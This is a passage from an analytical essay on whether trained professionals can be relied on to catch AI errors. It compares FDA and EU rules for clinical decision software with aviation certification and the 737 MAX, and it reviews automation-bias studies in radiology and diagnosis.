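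The new guidance also asks makers to avoid overloading professionals with information. Gonzalez and Newberger read this as a sign that the FDA expects less detailed disclosure than before, which helps companies protect their algorithms. A short explanation may be better if doctors would ignore a long one, but it could also leave out the fact that would have revealed an error. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA was too cautious about low-risk software in the past, but they question whether it has now, to some extent, put innovation ahead of patient safety.

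### Prescriptions and the learned intermediary

The idea that a doctor can protect a patient from a dangerous product is much older than software. Since 1951, federal law has separated prescription drugs from those people can buy on their own. A drug needs a prescription if its toxicity or method of use makes it unsafe without a licensed practitioner's supervision.

A similar rule applies to medical devices. Makers normally have to provide directions that let a layperson use the device safely. Makers of prescription devices don't, because a device belongs in that category only if no such directions could be adequate. They must instead give practitioners the information they need. Makers of over-the-counter products may have to test whether ordinary people can follow the label.

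Section 520(o)(1)(E) exempts qualifying decision software from device regulation entirely. Prescription status is a much narrower exemption. It changes the required directions and who can obtain the device, but the maker may still have to prove to the FDA that the device is safe and effective.

When patients sue over drugs and devices, most US states apply the learned intermediary doctrine. Under it, a maker that adequately warns the doctor has no duty to warn the patient directly. The doctor knows the patient, chooses the treatment and can explain technical warnings, while the maker usually doesn't meet the patient. The name comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a 1966 federal appeals case about a drug that damaged a patient's eyesight.

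Courts have made exceptions where the doctor does little of this. Some require makers to warn patients directly about vaccines given in mass campaigns. In 1985 the highest court in Massachusetts did the same for birth control pills, partly because women often chose the pill themselves and saw a doctor about it only once a year. In 1999 New Jersey's highest court limited the doctrine for products that companies advertise directly to consumers. In each case the court considered the doctor's actual role and did not assume that a prescription meant careful individual judgement.

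Courts have had few chances to apply the doctrine to AI, so when Michelle Mello and Neel Guha examined the liability risks of medical AI in 2024, they relied largely on cases about older software. One useful comparison is *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), in which Washington's Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought it as well as the surgeon. The hospital decided which surgeons could use the robot, so it needed to know the dangers. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model and decides which staff can use it is in much the same position. But the surgeon controlled the robot throughout, so the case doesn't settle what happens when software makes recommendations.

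The legal scholars Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen argue in *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (2024) that existing liability rules suit medical AI poorly, because the systems are opaque and their performance varies from place to place. They would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries, but shift liability to developers that withhold the information hospitals need to monitor the system. Their proposal shows a weakness in treating doctors as learned intermediaries for AI. Doctors can guard patients only against dangers they know about, and they can't tell patients how well a model works for people like them if the developer hasn't measured it.

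### Is the doctor's check enough?

Supporters of the exemption can point out that doctors already rely on textbooks, guidelines and colleagues, and the FDA approves none of them. Doctors can also lose their licences or be sued for malpractice. They can argue that software that names its sources and leaves the decision to the doctor is like a searchable textbook, and that requiring years of evidence for it would be excessive.

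Delay also harms patients. MedTech Dive reported that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but, according to a government spokesperson, none that uses generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a possible exception, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. It uses a language model for conversation but follows a fixed protocol underneath. Whether or not that product counts as generative AI, doctors limited to authorised generative AI would have almost nothing to use.

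Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, argues that the expense of gathering evidence can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Both have an interest in lighter rules, but companies do seem to be avoiding device regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that many are concentrating on products that don't trigger it because nobody wants to be the "guinea pig".

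The main argument against the exemption is that patients bear the risk when doctors miss the software's errors, and nobody has measured how often doctors catch them. In the formula for expected harm, the exemption depends on a high catch rate. Yet the law requires only that the maker intend the doctor to be able to review the recommendation, so a tool whose users catch 30% of its errors can qualify on the same terms as one whose users catch 90%. At the March briefing, the FDA official said the agency may ask for usability testing if it doubts that doctors can review a product, but has no specific recommendations on what the testing should show.

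Malpractice law gives doctors a reason to check the software's recommendations, but it doesn't give them time to do so. The FDA's limit on time-critical decisions concerns the urgency of the patient's condition, so software can still be exempt when the doctor using it has a full waiting room and eight minutes for a routine case. That doctor may check just as little as one in an emergency.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies, rather than health professionals, responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. These groups have a financial interest in shifting liability, and their argument concerns regulated devices. But if doctors are poorly equipped to evaluate generative AI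 that the FDA has reviewed, they are probably no better equipped to evaluate software it hasn't reviewed.

Language models make independent review harder still. A program that follows a guideline can show which rule it applied, but a language model's written explanation may not match how it produced the answer. This matters because the mammogram program failed partly for not showing which variables influenced its recommendation. The FDA official said software using a language model may qualify if it lets a professional review the basis of its recommendations. The January guidance doesn't address AI directly, and Covington notes that it leaves open how the FDA will treat chatbots for clinicians.

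Developers could reply that a doctor doesn't need to know how the model works inside. If it recommends a drug and links to the relevant page of a guideline, the doctor can read the page and compare it with the patient's record, much as they would check a colleague's suggestion. This reply works well for a narrow claim with a clear source, but less well when a model draws on 200 pages of notes to suggest a rare diagnosis. Citations would help the doctor catch false statements, but the doctor would still have to read much of the record to notice what the model had overlooked.

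The case for the exemption is therefore strongest when checking an answer is much quicker than finding it. The allergy tool easily meets this condition. A model that is useful mainly because it draws on more text than a doctor has time to read may not, even if all its users are excellent doctors.

### Grading software by the harm it could do

The European Union has no equivalent exemption. Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The software is in class IIb if the decisions it informs could lead to serious deterioration in health or to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The class doesn't depend on whether the user is a doctor or a patient, so both versions of the allergy tool would probably fall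 in the same one. Other parts of the Regulation do add requirements for products that laypeople use.

The difference from the US affects even ordinary software. The FDA lists alerts about drug interactions as exempt, provided the doctor can review their basis. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that software that uses a patient's data to detect interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, although the product in that case was for hospital doctors. The EU approach protects patients whose doctors miss errors, but makers have to pay for an assessment even when doctors would easily catch the errors. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would put some software in lower classes.

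The FDA has since considered its own graded approach for devices that use generative AI. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a discussion paper the agency released in August 2026 rates software on two scales. One runs from giving information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how much harm relying on a wrong answer could cause. According to Innolitics, advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the harm scale, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high. Innolitics also notes that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an answer less directive.

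The user's training still matters in this scheme. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA considers functions for patients potentially riskier than those for professionals, because patients may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. But the user's training would affect how much evidence a maker needs, whereas under section 520(o)(1)(E) it can determine whether the maker needs any.

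The paper is only a request for comments, and it had received more than 500 when RAPS reported on them in *GenAI*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper doesn't explain which generative AI functions are devices. The two scales would therefore apply only to software that the exemption doesn't cover. Because Congress wrote the exemption into the statute, the FDA can't replace it with a graded system on its own.

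## How aviation sets standards by who is on board

Aviation rules, unlike those for medical software, start with who could get hurt. An amateur can build and fly an aeroplane without meeting any design standard, provided it carries no paying passengers and mostly avoids flying over crowds. An airliner must go through years of tests and analysis before it can carry passengers.

### A ranking of who deserves protection

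In 2012 the management board of EASA asked a working group how to regulate general aviation, which is roughly all civil flying outside the airlines. The group proposed a ranking of the people an aircraft can hurt, from those for whom a regulator should accept the least risk to those for whom it can accept the most:

1. Uninvolved third parties
2. Fare-paying passengers on commercial flights
3. Involved third parties, such as air show spectators and airport ground workers
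4. People who work in the air, such as aircrew
5. Passengers on non-commercial flights, whom the group preferred to call participants
6. Private pilots on non-commercial flights

Consent explains the two ends of the list, since people who live under a flight path are bystanders and a private pilot is clearly a participant. It doesn't explain why airline passengers come second, because they chose to fly and know that planes sometimes crash. But they lack control, since they can't inspect the engines or call off the take-off when fog comes in.

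The group argues for lighter regulation of private flying mainly because private pilots have control over the risk they take. They decide whether the weather is good enough and then bear the consequences. EASA's *European General Aviation Safety Strategy Discussion Paper* (2012), which makes the argument more fully, adds that passengers on these flights are usually much closer to the decision than airline passengers are, and can choose not to come.

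The group also argued that airlines need a common standard because an airline that spends less on safety can undercut a more careful rival until one of its planes crashes. Private pilots don't face this competitive pressure, since one who cancels a flight loses only a day out. Cost is another reason for different standards. An airliner may fly 4,000 hours a year and a private plane only 50 to 100, so equipment with the same yearly cost is 40 to 80 times as expensive per flight hour in the private plane.

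The argument about competition is a problem for anyone who wants a lighter standard for professional AI tools. A clinic whose doctors skim the AI's answers can see more patients than one whose doctors check them, so the competitive pressure on a trained user at work is more like an airline's than a hobby pilot's.

In return for lighter rules, the group wanted private flyers to know their flights might be less safe than an airline's, so that they could accept the risk knowingly. It conceded that general aviation had a worse safety record.

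The group included regulators as well as pilots' associations and industry bodies, which had an interest in lighter rules. It was also reassured by the public's apparent acceptance of current accident levels, which is no better evidence of consent than Starr's accident records were. The ranking has no numbers, so a regulator can't work out from it how much more risk a private pilot may take than an airline passenger. Its order is easier to defend, except perhaps for where it places spectators, who have no more control over a stunt plane than passengers have over an airliner.

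A patient whose doctor uses a diagnostic aid is in much the same position as a fare-paying passenger. The patient has agreed to treatment, depends on a professional and can't check the instruments. That would put patients second from the top in aviation's ranking, however good the doctor is.

### Three grades of proof

US regulators have a similar idea, which they call the safety continuum. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (MOSAIC, 2025), a large revision of the rules for small aircraft, explains that the agency makes certification more rigorous as the public's exposure to risk rises. The FAA's *Summary of MOSAIC Final Rule in Safety Continuum View* (2025) compares the resulting grades.

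| | Experimental | Light-sport | Fully certified small aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the design is safe | None | The maker declares that the aircraft meets industry standards | The FAA approves the design against its own standards |
| Paying passengers | No, except on flights that support spaceflight | No | Yes, for most types |
| Other paid work in the air | Research and development only | Yes, for some aircraft, since July 2026 | Yes |
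| Flights over densely populated areas | Only with the FAA's permission | Yes | Yes |
| Seats in an aeroplane | No limit | Up to 4 | Up to 19 passengers |

Amateur-built aircraft are one kind of experimental aircraft. The FAA has no design requirements for their materials, structural strength or instruments, according to *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2023), the agency's proposal that led to MOSAIC. Owners may use these aircraft only for education and recreation.

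Other limits make up for the missing proof. The law firm Shackelford notes that operators must tell each passenger that the aircraft is experimental. Operators must also fly only by day and in visual conditions unless the FAA authorises otherwise.

The restriction on populated areas is looser than it sounds. EAA's *Are homebuilt aircraft allowed to operate over densely populated areas?* explains that the usual limitations let a pilot cross a town during take-off or landing, or at any time if the plane is high enough to land after an engine failure without endangering people below. The boundary is also vague. The FAA wrote in a letter about this and similar rules that it couldn't define their terms exactly.

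Under these grades, the least trained pilots may fly aircraft whose safety has been less thoroughly proven, which is the reverse of an expert-user exemption. A sport pilot certificate, the basic licence for flying light-sport aircraft, takes 20 hours of training, while a private pilot needs at least 40, according to Paul Brinkmann in *Aerospace America*. The lighter standard makes sense only because few people are exposed to the risk and most of them chose to take it.

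When the FAA takes a pilot's limited training into account, it can require more of the aircraft. MOSAIC lets sport pilots fly helicopters for the first time, but only models with simplified flight controls. According to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*, the automation in these aircraft must prevent loss of control in likely circumstances, whatever the pilot does. An equivalent rule for AI would require the public version of a medical model to have protections that the doctors' version could omit.

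### MOSAIC and the accident record

The FAA published the MOSAIC rule in July 2025. Until then, a light-sport aeroplane could have up to two seats, weigh up to 1,320 pounds if it operated from land, and fly at up to 120 knots. The new rule removes the weight limit and allows up to four seats, speeds of up to 250 knots, retractable landing gear, and electric or turbine engines. Sport pilots can fly many of these aircraft but may still carry only one passenger. With extra training and a medical check, they can also fly at night. The changes for pilots took effect in October 2025 and those for aircraft certification in July 2026.

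The FAA expects this relaxation to improve safety. The weight limit had ruled out sturdier airframes and some safety equipment. A more useful light-sport plane might also attract buyers who would otherwise choose an experimental one, which doesn't have to meet any design standard. Similarly, strict rules for health apps could push patients towards general chatbots that the rules don't cover.

The FAA compared light-sport aeroplanes with the most similar planes in the other grades, all with a single piston engine and fixed landing gear, to see whether lighter certification had led to more deaths. In data going back to 2011, the fatal accident rate for light-sport planes was lower than for amateur-built ones and higher than for fully certified ones. The agency had expected this order and took it as support for the system. The pilots' association AOPA writes that experimental aircraft never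 had as good a safety record as certified aeroplanes.

The gap in safety isn't easy to measure. The FAA's *2024 Continued Operational Safety (COS) Report* (2025) lists 96 fatal accidents and 126 deaths in factory-built light-sport aircraft between July 2004 and September 2024. With so few accidents each year, the rate varies widely, from 3.47 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2013 to 5.33 in 2016, 1.49 in 2020 and 1.69 in 2023. For 2013 to 2023 as a whole, the rate was about 2.7.

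For comparison, Flying's *McSpadden Report Shows Decline in General Aviation Accidents for 2023* gives a rate of 0.65 for all US general aviation in 2023. But that rate includes business jets with professional crews, so the difference exaggerates the effect of certification.

Much of the difference may come from who flies and what they fly. The median age of the pilots in the fatal light-sport accidents was 63. The type of aircraft matters a great deal too. Trikes, which are roughly hang-gliders with an engine and a seat, have had 23 fatal accidents for 194 aircraft now on the register, or about 12%. For light-sport aeroplanes the figure is about 2%, although both belong to the same grade. (Nobody has published the hours flown by each type, so trikes may simply fly more, though probably not six times as much.)

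The FAA attributed 84 of the 96 fatal accidents to the pilot. Design or manufacturing caused or contributed to only 12. But in 66 of the accidents the pilot lost control in flight, and a plane's design affects how easily it stalls and how much warning the pilot gets. Stricter certification that required more forgiving designs might have saved some of those pilots, even though nothing was wrong with the aircraft they had.

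Letting manufacturers declare their own compliance also creates a problem. In 2010 the FAA assessed 14 makers of light-sport aircraft, and most of the facilities it evaluated couldn't fully show that their planes met the standards as declared. The agency responded with regular audits, and its 2023 proposal added training for the employees who sign compliance statements.

All of these figures come from the old category of small, slow two-seaters. The larger aircraft became eligible only in July 2026, so nobody knows yet how many accidents they will have. The FAA is relying on the two-seaters' safety record to hold for heavier, faster planes carrying four people.

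### How the 737 MAX relied on its pilots

A private pilot's skill mostly protects the pilot, while an airline pilot's skill protects everyone in the cabin. Manufacturers count on the crew's skill when they certify an airliner, and may assume that the crew will notice and correct a system failure. In the formula for expected harm, this is an assumed catch rate.

Boeing made this kind of assumption about the 737 MAX. The plane had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. A high reading from a single sensor was enough to activate it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches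 on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

What if the sensor was wrong? The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, lists four of the assumptions Boeing used:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could override it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
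- This would take no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the heavy forces on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency steps they had learned by heart.

Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were the same for all its models and consistent with FAA guidance. Based on these assumptions, it classed an unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic". Under the guidance, a major failure could happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one had to be rarer than about once in a billion. The two limits differ by a factor of 10,000, and which one applied depended largely on what Boeing expected pilots to do in the first few seconds.

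Boeing did test this on pilots in a simulator. It moved the stabiliser the way MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column grow heavy. But the test left out the faulty sensor that would cause this in a real plane. A false reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Without these warnings, the pilots in the simulator had one clear problem to solve. In March 2016, when Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, pilots assessed the hazard in a simulator again, and Boeing kept the same classification.

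The NTSB doesn't identify the pilots in these tests. A US House committee's final report from 2020 describes one of them, a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic. The FAA's guidance assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. Test pilots are unusually skilled and know that something is about to go wrong, so an ordinary airline crew would probably have taken longer.

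Airline crews faced the real failure on three flights. The first was a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018. The stick shaker started at take-off and didn't stop. The crew noticed the plane trimming itself nose-down after it had done so several times, and the captain cut power to the stabiliser motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew the rest of the way using manual trim.

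The next day another crew took the same plane. Over six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots repeatedly countered it, but they didn't fully counter the last few movements, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Neither crew could have read about MCAS in the pilots' manual, because Boeing had left it out with the FAA's agreement.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency order that described the symptoms and told pilots to cut power to the electric trim and leave it off. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew had the same failure, discussed the cutout switches and evidently used them. But the nose was still trimmed downwards, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight data suggests that the trim power was back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down again,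 and all 157 people on board died.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to the failure immediately and correctly. Only one of the three crews that faced it, on the first Lion Air flight, landed safely, and even that crew took several activations to work out what was happening. That landing gives some support to people in the industry who blamed the pilots, but a safety assessment has to hold for the pilots airlines actually employ, on a flight where several alarms are going off at once.

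The NTSB reached much the same view. It concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. It also pointed out that experts generally want aircraft designs to limit the consequences of human error. Its seven recommendations asked the FAA to:

- make Boeing reassess the MAX with every alert that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where needed
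- require the same of manufacturers of all other US-certified airliners, and notify foreign regulators
- develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about pilots, then write them into its rules
- set design standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, then require those systems on airliners

These concerns dated back to at least 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make an error with a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB thought better methods probably existed, but manufacturers still didn't have to use them.

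The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had rewritten MCAS to compare both sensors and shut itself off if they disagreed. The new version could act only once each time the angle of attack rose too high, and pilots could always overpower it with the column. Pilots also had to train in a simulator before flying the plane. Regulators from the US, Canada, Brazil and the EU tested the new training on airline crews with different levels of experience, who represented the intended users much better than one test pilot. The training mattered, but most of the repair made the plane depend less on its pilots.

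The rules have changed more slowly. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which was supposed to make manufacturers base their risk calculations on realistic response times. It also barred the FAA from approving new airliner designs after December 2022 unless their alerting systems help crews decide what to do first. When the deadline arrived, Congress exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing add another check on the angle of attack and a way to silence a false stick shaker. The FAA revised its main rule on safety assessments in 2024, but mostly to deal with hidden faults that become dangerous when something else fails, not with crews misreading a burst of alarms.

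### AI in the cockpit

Aviation authorities are working out how to approve AI that would help pilots or take over some of their tasks. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA sorts these systems by how much authority the human keeps. At level 1, the AI gives information or suggests an action, and the pilot decides. At level 2, the pilot and the AI work as a team. The AI may carry out tasks while the pilot monitors it and keeps full authority, or the two may share authority and divide the work as they go. Level 3 systems act largely on their own, and a human steps in only after an alert, or not at all. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI, which covers levels 1 and 2.

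The concept paper requires developers to do more than put a pilot in the seat. They must provide explanations that pilots can understand in the time available, and design the system so that it doesn't encourage mistakes. They must also assess whether pilots will come to rely on it too heavily or lose skills, and plan training to prevent this. These requirements address automation bias more directly than the FDA's guidance on doctors' software, which mostly concerns whether a professional could review the answer.

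The FAA's roadmap for AI safety, also from 2024, is less detailed about the crew. The agency warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and operate it. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight, which are harder to certify because they can change after approval. It also wants to use the safety continuum, gaining experience with AI in low-risk uses before allowing it in high-risk ones.

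Introducing AI in small aircraft first would keep early failures away from airline passengers, but it would provide weaker evidence about how well airline crews supervise AI. A hobby pilot who flies alone for 50 hours a year has different training and habits from an airline pilot, and has no second pilot to notice a mistake. An AI system that does well in those conditions may be ready for an airliner, but regulators would still have to test it with airline crews.

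Those tests will be harder to design than the ones Boeing should have run. With MCAS, engineers could have fed the simulator a false sensor reading and watched how pilots coped with the alerts that followed. An AI system can be wrong even when every part is working and no alarm sounds, for example if it mistakes a taxiway for a runway in snow. The pilot can then catch the error only by looking out of the window, so a realistic test has to include convincing wrong answers that pilots aren't warned about.

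## How often trained users catch AI errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each in a BI-RADS category, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. No such product existed, and the researchers controlled the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

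The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% in the moderately experienced group and from 82.3% to 45.5% in the very experienced group. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews these results alongside later work on AI in diagnosis.

The scores on the wrong suggestions are roughly catch rates, so they can be used in the formula for expected harm. Suppose a real AI system is wrong in 5% of cases. The least experienced radiologists would misread 80.2% of those, or about 4.0% of all cases, while the most experienced would misread 54.5%, or about 2.7% of all cases. Cutting the AI's error rate by about a third, to 3.4%, would bring the least experienced group down to the same 2.7%.

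That is much less than the eightfold cut in the earlier, invented example. The least experienced radiologists, all of them doctors, scored about 20%, the figure the example assumed for people at home.

The AI's suggestions were wrong in 12 of the experiment's 40 test cases (30%), far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's health depended on the answers. With a real patient, radiologists might check more carefully and catch more errors, but if the AI erred only once in a hundred cases, they might stop checking and catch fewer. The radiologists also saw a suggestion every time, so the scores don't show how many of the 12 images they would have misread unaided. And because all the participants were radiologists, the experiment can't show how doctors compare with patients.

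### Good results despite missed errors

AI has helped radiologists find more cancers in real breast screening. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each image. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

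AI also helped doctors in a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients. Software that marks suspicious spots on the video raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

These results are possible even if users catch few of the AI's errors. A radiologist who misses half of an AI's errors can still do better with it than without it if the AI is seldom wrong and often finds what the radiologist would have overlooked. Sánchez suggests that the form of the output also matters. When software marks a spot on an image, a doctor can check it quickly.

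However, when the AI misses a cancer, doctors have no mark to check. In another of the studies Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many cases the AI got wrong. In MASAI, many such misses would have shown up as cancers between screening rounds, so the benefits seem to have made up for them, at least in that programme.

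### How much expertise helps

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readers with different levels of experience. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) that didn't exist. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of those scans unremarkable without the false marks, but only 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable either way, so the AI didn't mislead them, although they suspected an aneurysm in about a third of these scans even without it.

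Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to judge from medical records whether children might have autism. The published percentages imply that the clinicians made only ten decisions after receiving wrong AI advice. Trainees made four of these decisions and got none right, while fully trained clinicians made six and got four right.

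Both studies compare clinicians with other clinicians. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) is closer to a comparison of experts with the public, because it tests tutors and people from an online panel on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the panel members 75.5%.

The table applies the calculation from the mammography experiment to each comparison. The last column gives the share of the AI's errors a developer would have to remove for the less trained group to make as few mistakes as the more trained group.

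| Task | Less trained: right when the AI was wrong | More trained: right when the AI was wrong | Equivalent cut in AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms | 19.8% | 45.5% | 32% |
| Rejecting false aneurysms | 23.3% | 63.3% | 52% |
| Referring children for autism | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 | Too few decisions |
| Judging tutoring | 24.5% | 34.0% | 13% |

Expertise helped in every row, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports the same pattern among radiology residents. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy early in training but not later. But none of the measured advantages comes near the 88% cut in the invented example. The gap between doctors and patients could plausibly be larger, since a pharmacist's knowledge may help more with a dose than a tutor's knowledge helps with an AI label. No one has measured that gap, so a regulator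 that assumed a 90% catch rate would be relying on an unproven estimate of expert performance, as Boeing did with the pilots of the 737 MAX.

### Wrong advice from language models

Checking a language model's diagnosis can take much longer than checking a mark on a scan, and sometimes as long as working out the diagnosis from scratch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, states that people defer more to an AI's answer when it is harder to verify. This probably lowers the share of errors that trained users catch.

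In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional help from the language model GPT-4o. Half received its normal advice. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the doctors with normal advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

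The second pair of figures combines cases with sound advice and cases with faulty advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the doctors in the second group were right about 62% of the time when the advice was wrong. That is better than the radiologists did, but the doctors could choose whether to look at the advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some doctors may have avoided errors because they never saw the faulty advice.

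Some of the errors that doctors make with AI would have happened anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation but displayed its possible diagnoses in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

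The difference could be due to chance. The 38.8% matters more for an expert-user exemption, because it suggests that the same cases are hard for doctors and AI systems. A doctor who catches nine out of ten errors on ordinary cases may catch far fewer of an AI's actual errors if most of them occur on cases the doctor would also get wrong.

Overall, the doctors did better with the assistant, including the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. But the cases were unusually difficult, the unaided doctors couldn't look anything up, and an employee of the company that makes the assistant co-wrote the paper.

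In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 medical students three written cases. Students with GPT-4o named the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those with only ordinary sources such as Google. They also did slightly better than the model alone, which was right 71.6% of the time.

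The exception was a case of rheumatoid arthritis in a 20-year-old woman. Before consulting the model, 73.5% of the students in the GPT-4o group had the correct diagnosis. The model usually suggested a childhood form of arthritis, and afterwards only 52.9% were correct. Two students who had the right answer asked the model about the age limit for the childhood disease and kept their own diagnosis.

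Across all three cases the model was wrong 29 times, and the trial's totals imply that the students still ended up with the right answer about 14 of those times (48%), slightly above the score of the very experienced radiologists. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but the students had the advantage of having to write down their own diagnosis before they saw the model's, and a tool for doctors could require the same.

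### Training users about AI errors

A doctor who knows a great deal about breast cancer can still know very little about how an AI system fails. An exemption based on a medical licence accounts only for medical knowledge, so it matters whether teaching doctors how AI systems fail helps them catch a larger share of errors.

The doctors in the trial with planted errors had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. The course clearly didn't fully protect them from being misled by the errors. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done worse without the course.

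*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a related trial of 58 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had received AI training. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. Trained doctors can evidently gain a lot from a model, but this trial also doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the model.

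Warnings are the cheapest form of training, but they have little effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to false answers from AI and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes relied on its diagnostic advice about as much as students who did not.

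Specific information about where an AI system tends to fail looks more promising. In one study from the review, such descriptions helped people find the system's errors in three kinds of task. For example, a doctor who knows that a model often overlooks kidney problems when suggesting doses can check for that error. The evidence is still limited, and a developer would have to find these weaknesses and update the descriptions whenever it changed the model.

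Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish sources from explanations. A link to a source makes an answer easier to check and tends to reduce reliance on wrong answers. An explanation without a source can make people rely more on an answer whether it's right or wrong. This supports the FDA's preference for software that names the guideline it follows, and it's a reason to doubt that a fluent account of a model's reasoning gives a doctor much protection against its errors.

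In a Radiological Society of North America press release on the mammography experiment, Dratsch also suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. The experiment didn't test any of these ideas.

### Whether the skill lasts

Doctors who use AI every day may become worse at working without it. If so, a trial conducted when the AI was introduced would overstate the share of its errors that doctors catch a few years later.

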